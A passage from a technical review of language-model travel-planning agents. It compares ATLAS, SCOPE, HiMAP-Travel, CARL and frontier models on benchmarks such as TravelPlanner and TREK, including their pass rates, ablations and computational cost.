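CARL's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning grew with model size among the Qwen3 models that could already plan a little. In a separate BlocksWorld test, CARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 24.6% to 29.8% and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.0% to 93.0%. These are still small models. Wu and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters and leave open whether their findings apply to much larger ones.

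General training had not taught large models to respect constraints reliably by mid-2026. In *TREK* (July 2026), a travel-planning test, GPT-5.6 produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the 533 tasks that had a solution. It invented nothing in 94.9% of tasks and correctly refused 97.0% of impossible requests, but it met all of the traveler's stated and unstated needs only 50.7% of the time. Newer models may do better, and these results don't show that a reward like CARL's would solve the problem.

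Hao and colleagues' solver-based system was far more accurate than the CARL-trained model on the same 180 TravelPlanner requests (93.3% against 56.1%), even though it also had to gather the travel information itself. But it took about four minutes per request, compared with about 10 seconds for the CARL-trained model.

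## What do systems that combine these methods achieve?

A travel-planning agent has to find out what is available and do what the traveler asked, so it can use several of these methods at once. Researchers have tested most combined systems on TravelPlanner, where they get between about a fifth and nine tenths of plans right. Much of that range reflects how much information about the benchmark each system was given beforehand.

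### One request, three systems

Suppose one person wants to travel from Pittsburgh to Baltimore for three days and spend at most $1,200. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows how its system divides this request among five agents that all run on the same language model. A search agent looks up options, and a constraint manager reads the request and the search results and lists the constraints, including unstated ones. A planner drafts an itinerary, and a checker compares it with the list. The planner can revise a faulty draft, with up to three checks in all. If the checker decides no plan can work with the available options, a search advisor identifies what is missing and sends the search agent back for it, up to ten times.

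For the Baltimore trip, the first search returned the drive from Pittsburgh, rooms, restaurants and attractions. The constraint manager listed the budget and dates, and added that the traveler had to return to Pittsburgh and that the room's minimum stay could not exceed two nights. The planner proposed driving both ways, but the checker marked the problem unsolvable because the search results did not include the drive back. The search advisor then requested flights in both directions, and the next plan used them.

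The second plan is arguably worse. The constraint manager had already put the round trip by car at $40. The first plan had time for lunch and a visit to the harbor on the first day, but in the second the traveler lands at 17:49 and has time only for dinner. The checker is a language model, so it can reject a plan that most people would accept.

*Programming over Thinking* (Goh, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, which separates the reasoning about one request from solver functions whose code stays the same for all requests of that kind. For the Baltimore trip, the language model would mainly have to supply inputs such as the cities, the dates and the $1,200 limit. In the solver-based system from Hao and colleagues, the model instead writes new code for every request.

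*HiMAP-Travel* splits the trip by day. A coordinator would give each of the three days a role, such as departure or return, and suggest how much of the $1,200 to spend on it. Three day planners would then work at the same time without reading each other's reasoning. A program keeps a shared record of the money they have committed, the restaurants and attractions they have chosen, and how they are traveling between cities. Each planner submits its finished day to the program, which handles one submission at a time. If two planners pick the same restaurant, the program accepts the first submission and rejects the second, and the second planner has to choose another restaurant.

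A day planner that can't find a workable plan reports why, along with the size of any budget shortfall. The program then cancels the plans for every day, and the coordinator divides the trip again, for up to three rounds. About 89% of requests need only one round. This design assumes that canceling is free, which is true of many hotel reservations but not of a nonrefundable ticket.

The three systems find, store and check constraints in different ways:

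| | What finds the constraints | Where the system keeps them | What checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A language model, from the request and the search results | A written list | A language model |
| SCOPE | A language model, from the request | Inputs to the solver functions | The functions |
| HiMAP-Travel | A language model, from the request | A shared record for the budget, repeated venues and transport | A program for those three, and the planning model for the rest |

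HiMAP-Travel did much better on some of the constraints in its shared record than on two that it leaves to the model. With Qwen3-8B, almost none of its plans repeated a restaurant or an attraction, but only 42.9% met the traveler's room-type requirement and 32.7% met house rules such as allowing pets.

### Which scores are comparable?

Each row of the next table compares two systems that used the same base model on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. All the systems had to look up their own flights, rooms and restaurants. DeepTravel is a method for training a single agent that plans the days in order. *HiMAP-Travel* uses its own version of DeepTravel, trained on the same 45 requests and with the same algorithm as the HiMAP-Travel system.

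| Base model | Simpler system | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct: 19.5% | ATLAS: 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct: 10.4% | ATLAS: 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | DeepTravel: 34.9% | HiMAP-Travel: 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | DeepTravel: 44.0% | HiMAP-Travel: 52.7% |

The combined system did better in every row, but the choice of model mattered about as much. ATLAS with Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than plain ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model had a larger effect on the LLM-Modulo loop of critics. According to Hao and colleagues, the loop reached 20% on TravelPlanner with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

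Comparisons between rows are less reliable. *HiMAP-Travel* reports a lead of almost 18 points over ATLAS, but its models were trained on TravelPlanner requests and the models in ATLAS were not. Training can also produce a high score without a team of planners. Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which had to find its own information, reached 62.8%.

Some other well-known scores don't belong in the table. CARL scored 56.1% on 180 requests with all the travel information supplied, and Hao and colleagues' system scored 93.9% using handwritten code for most kinds of constraint.

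SCOPE scored 93.1% with GPT-4o, which Goh and colleagues describe as a 61.6% gain over the best baseline, a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. If that means percentage points, the baseline scored 31.5%. In Gundawar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored only 8.3% when it answered directly, even though it was given the travel information, so the two sets of tests probably used different conditions.

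### What each part contributes

Choi and colleagues tested the parts of ATLAS on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full system got 44.4% of plans right. Without the constraint manager it got 30.0%, and without the extra searches 31.1%.

One round of checking raised the pass rate from 17.8% to 29.4%, but five rounds raised it only to 32.2%. Further checks can't help when the hotel that would make the plan work is missing from the search results. With three rounds of checking, one extra search raised the pass rate from 31.1% to 40.6%, and five searches raised it to 44.4%.

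ATLAS was particularly good at satisfying world constraints that an agent can't learn from the request and finds only in search results. For instance, violations of hotels' minimum-stay rules fell from 33 to 4.

The tests of HiMAP-Travel used the same 180 requests with Qwen3-8B:

| | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% |
| No second round when a day doesn't work | 48.9% |
| No parallel planning | 45.6% |
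| No shared record | 43.2% |
| No coordinator | 39.8% |
| DeepTravel | 45.6% |

Without parallel planning or the shared record, HiMAP-Travel did no better than DeepTravel. The two parts probably depend on each other. Separate planners each have less text to process, but they need a way to avoid spending the same money twice.

HiMAP-Travel's training was also more consistent. Over four training runs, DeepTravel's test score with Qwen3-8B ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, while HiMAP-Travel's had a standard deviation of half a point. On the hardest third of the test requests, however, HiMAP-Travel led by just 3.4 points (29.3% against 25.9%).

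It is unclear how well the shared record controls spending. The failure analysis in *HiMAP-Travel* gives a budget violation rate of 4.1%, but only 71.2% of the validation plans met the budget under the benchmark's own scoring. Plans with missing or invented details automatically fail the user requirements, but at most about 14% of plans had this problem, so they don't account for the whole difference.

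### Better methods or more computation?

ATLAS makes many more calls to the model than ReAct does, so it might do better simply because it works for longer. Choi and colleagues also ran three other methods that use extra computation. Besides Reflexion, they tried EvoAgent, which generates and combines variants of an agent, and PMC, which has the model divide the task and delegate the parts. These are the results for 60 seven-day trips with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

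| | Final pass rate | Median time | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 11.7% | 3.8 minutes | 1,780 |
| ReAct with Reflexion | 0% | 5.4 minutes | 2,010 |
| PMC | 6.7% | 8.4 minutes | 16,560 |
| ReAct with EvoAgent | 3.3% | 8.8 minutes | 22,900 |
| ATLAS | 26.7% | 8.0 minutes | 24,070 |

EvoAgent used nearly as many tokens as ATLAS and did worse than plain ReAct, so extra computation alone doesn't explain ATLAS's gain. A stronger control would have ReAct write several fresh plans and let ATLAS's checker choose one. A similar control recovered most of the benefit of feedback in three of Stechly and colleagues' four tasks.

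A quarter of the seven-day trips each took ATLAS about 20 minutes or more to plan. Planning short trips took less time and succeeded more often. On three-day trips, ATLAS got 75.0% of plans right with a median time of about four minutes, while ReAct got 45.0% right in under a minute and a half.

HiMAP-Travel plans trips faster than DeepTravel but uses slightly more computation. With Qwen3-8B, it planned a seven-day trip in 72 seconds, compared with 190 seconds for DeepTravel, because up to three of its planners, each handling one day, ran at once. It used about 15% more tokens, and its total computing time was slightly higher. These times come from a local simulation with artificial database delays, so planning with a real booking site could be slower. They also exclude training.

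With GPT-4o, SCOPE was about 4.7 times as fast as the best baseline and cost less by a factor of 1.4. This is plausible because SCOPE reuses its code, so the model has less to write for each new request.

### Rules that belong to the benchmark

Repeating a restaurant and combining flights with driving remained common errors in ATLAS's plans. TravelPlanner forbids both, but Choi and colleagues point out that real travelers may not mind either. When they gave these two rules to the constraint manager, the validation score rose from 44.4% to 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 23.3% to 33.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. With Gemini, this gain was about as large as the gain from adding the constraint manager or the extra searches.

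HiMAP-Travel's shared record enforces much the same two rules in code, so its lead over ATLAS looks less impressive. On the validation requests, ATLAS with the two rules scored higher than HiMAP-Travel (59.4% against 52.8%), although ATLAS used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model than HiMAP-Travel's Qwen3-8B.

Choi and colleagues similarly object that the high scores of solver-based planning depend on someone knowing the constraints in advance. This matters most for a general assistant, which will encounter kinds of constraints that nobody has encoded.

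*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) uses the benchmark even more directly, scoring candidate plans with a function adapted from TravelPlanner's evaluation code. This is a reasonable way to study how well a model can search when it has an accurate checker, but an agent planning a real trip would need a checker from another source.

According to *CRAFT* (2026), a study of route planning, a system can get every plan right on benchmarks such as TravelPlanner without working out a route, because these benchmarks look up the travel time between places in a table. *CRAFT* excludes them from its tests for that reason.

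### Requests that change, and live search

ATLAS can also handle constraints that the user adds after the first plan. It tries to satisfy the new constraint with the options it has already found, and searches again only if that fails. Choi and colleagues tested this on Flex-TravelPlanner conversations in which the user added two constraints, one at a time. ATLAS met all the constraints in 33.6% of cases when the local constraint came first and 31.8% when the global constraint came first, compared with 15.3% and 17.2% respectively for ReAct. HiMAP-Travel, after training on similar conversations, reached about 37% in both orders. In these tests the user states each new constraint explicitly, whereas in AdaPlanBench the agent finds out about a constraint only by breaking it.

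In another experiment, Choi and colleagues replaced TravelPlanner's database with Google Search and moved the trips to August 2025. They dropped the requirements about room types and house rules, which ordinary searches rarely cover. After each plan, the agent received feedback on any constraints it had broken and could try again. The table shows the share of plans that met every constraint:

| | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
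|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with no division of work | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |

ATLAS's impressive final score depends on someone finding the errors. A traveler would probably notice a missing hotel but might not notice that a restaurant is in another city. On the first plan, ATLAS led ReAct by only five points. Choi and colleagues suggest that ATLAS's extra searches help less with live search because it offers so many options that a workable plan is easier to find.

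Feedback also raised the share of ATLAS's plans with no invented details from 76.1% to 92.2%, while ReAct's share stayed at about 76%. Another copy of the base model, with its own search tool, judged which details were invented, so these figures are less certain than those from a fixed database.

### Do frontier models need these systems?

The newest evidence on a frontier model with fairly ordinary tools comes from *TREK*, the July 2026 travel-planning test. Each agent had four search tools, a travel-time calculator and a notebook, and could make up to 15 calls, including the one that submitted the plan.

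TREK tests several things that TravelPlanner doesn't. Each visit has to fit within opening hours, and the traveler needs enough time to get from one place to the next on the same day. An agent that invents a single flight or hotel fails the whole task. A third of the 800 tasks are impossible because a named hotel, attraction or type of car doesn't exist, a flight route is missing, or the budget is too low. The agent has to refuse these tasks and give the right reason.

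TREK's 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars are artificial, so a hotel counts as bookable if it is in the database. This lets a program score every plan exactly, without a language model, and each task comes with a reference plan or refusal that earns full marks. Fifteen annotators, including five who work in travel, rated the reference plans 4.25 out of 5 on average for realism and feasibility. TREK doesn't fully answer CRAFT's objection, though, because agents have to leave enough time for a journey but don't have to work out which roads to take.

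Spending more tokens did not reliably help. These are five of the 15 models:

| | Solvable tasks fully correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 46,000 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 92,000 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6% | 68,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 270,000 |
| Nova-2-Lite | 2.6% | 324,000 |

The comparison between the two Kimi models suggests that longer reasoning doesn't help either, but the models are different versions, so reasoning may not be the cause. TREK did not test any Claude models, because they were unavailable where the researchers ran the experiments.

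GPT-5.6 most often failed to meet needs that the traveler didn't state. TREK defines 13 kinds of traveler, such as elderly people or people with children, and links each to certain facilities. The program checks whether the bookings in each city include one of those facilities. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks with such needs. Its next most common failure, leaving too little time to travel between places, affected 13.3%. The model that did worst on travel times failed that test 93.8% of the time.

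Some of these failures may come from TREK's definitions. The reference plans show that a perfect plan exists, but not that an agent could work out which facilities TREK counts. A real family might not care about everything on TREK's list, and might want something it leaves out. An agent could ask, but these tasks require it to plan from a single request.

No one has yet directly tested whether a current frontier model can match the combined systems. The TREK experiments didn't include ATLAS, SCOPE or HiMAP-Travel, and the published results for those three systems use older models. GPT-5 with ordinary tools planned 21.2% of TravelPlanner trips correctly, less than half the score of HiMAP-Travel, which used a much smaller trained model. Claude Opus 4.6 later planned 61.5% of DeepPlanning's trips correctly, so newer models may have closed much of this gap, but the two benchmarks are too different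 to tell.

A solver or a shared budget wouldn't fix most of GPT-5.6's errors on TREK. ATLAS's constraint manager suits the problem better because it also tries to infer constraints the traveler didn't state. But it failed to infer TravelPlanner's two unusual rules, which Choi and colleagues had to supply, and it might also fail to infer TREK's list of facilities.
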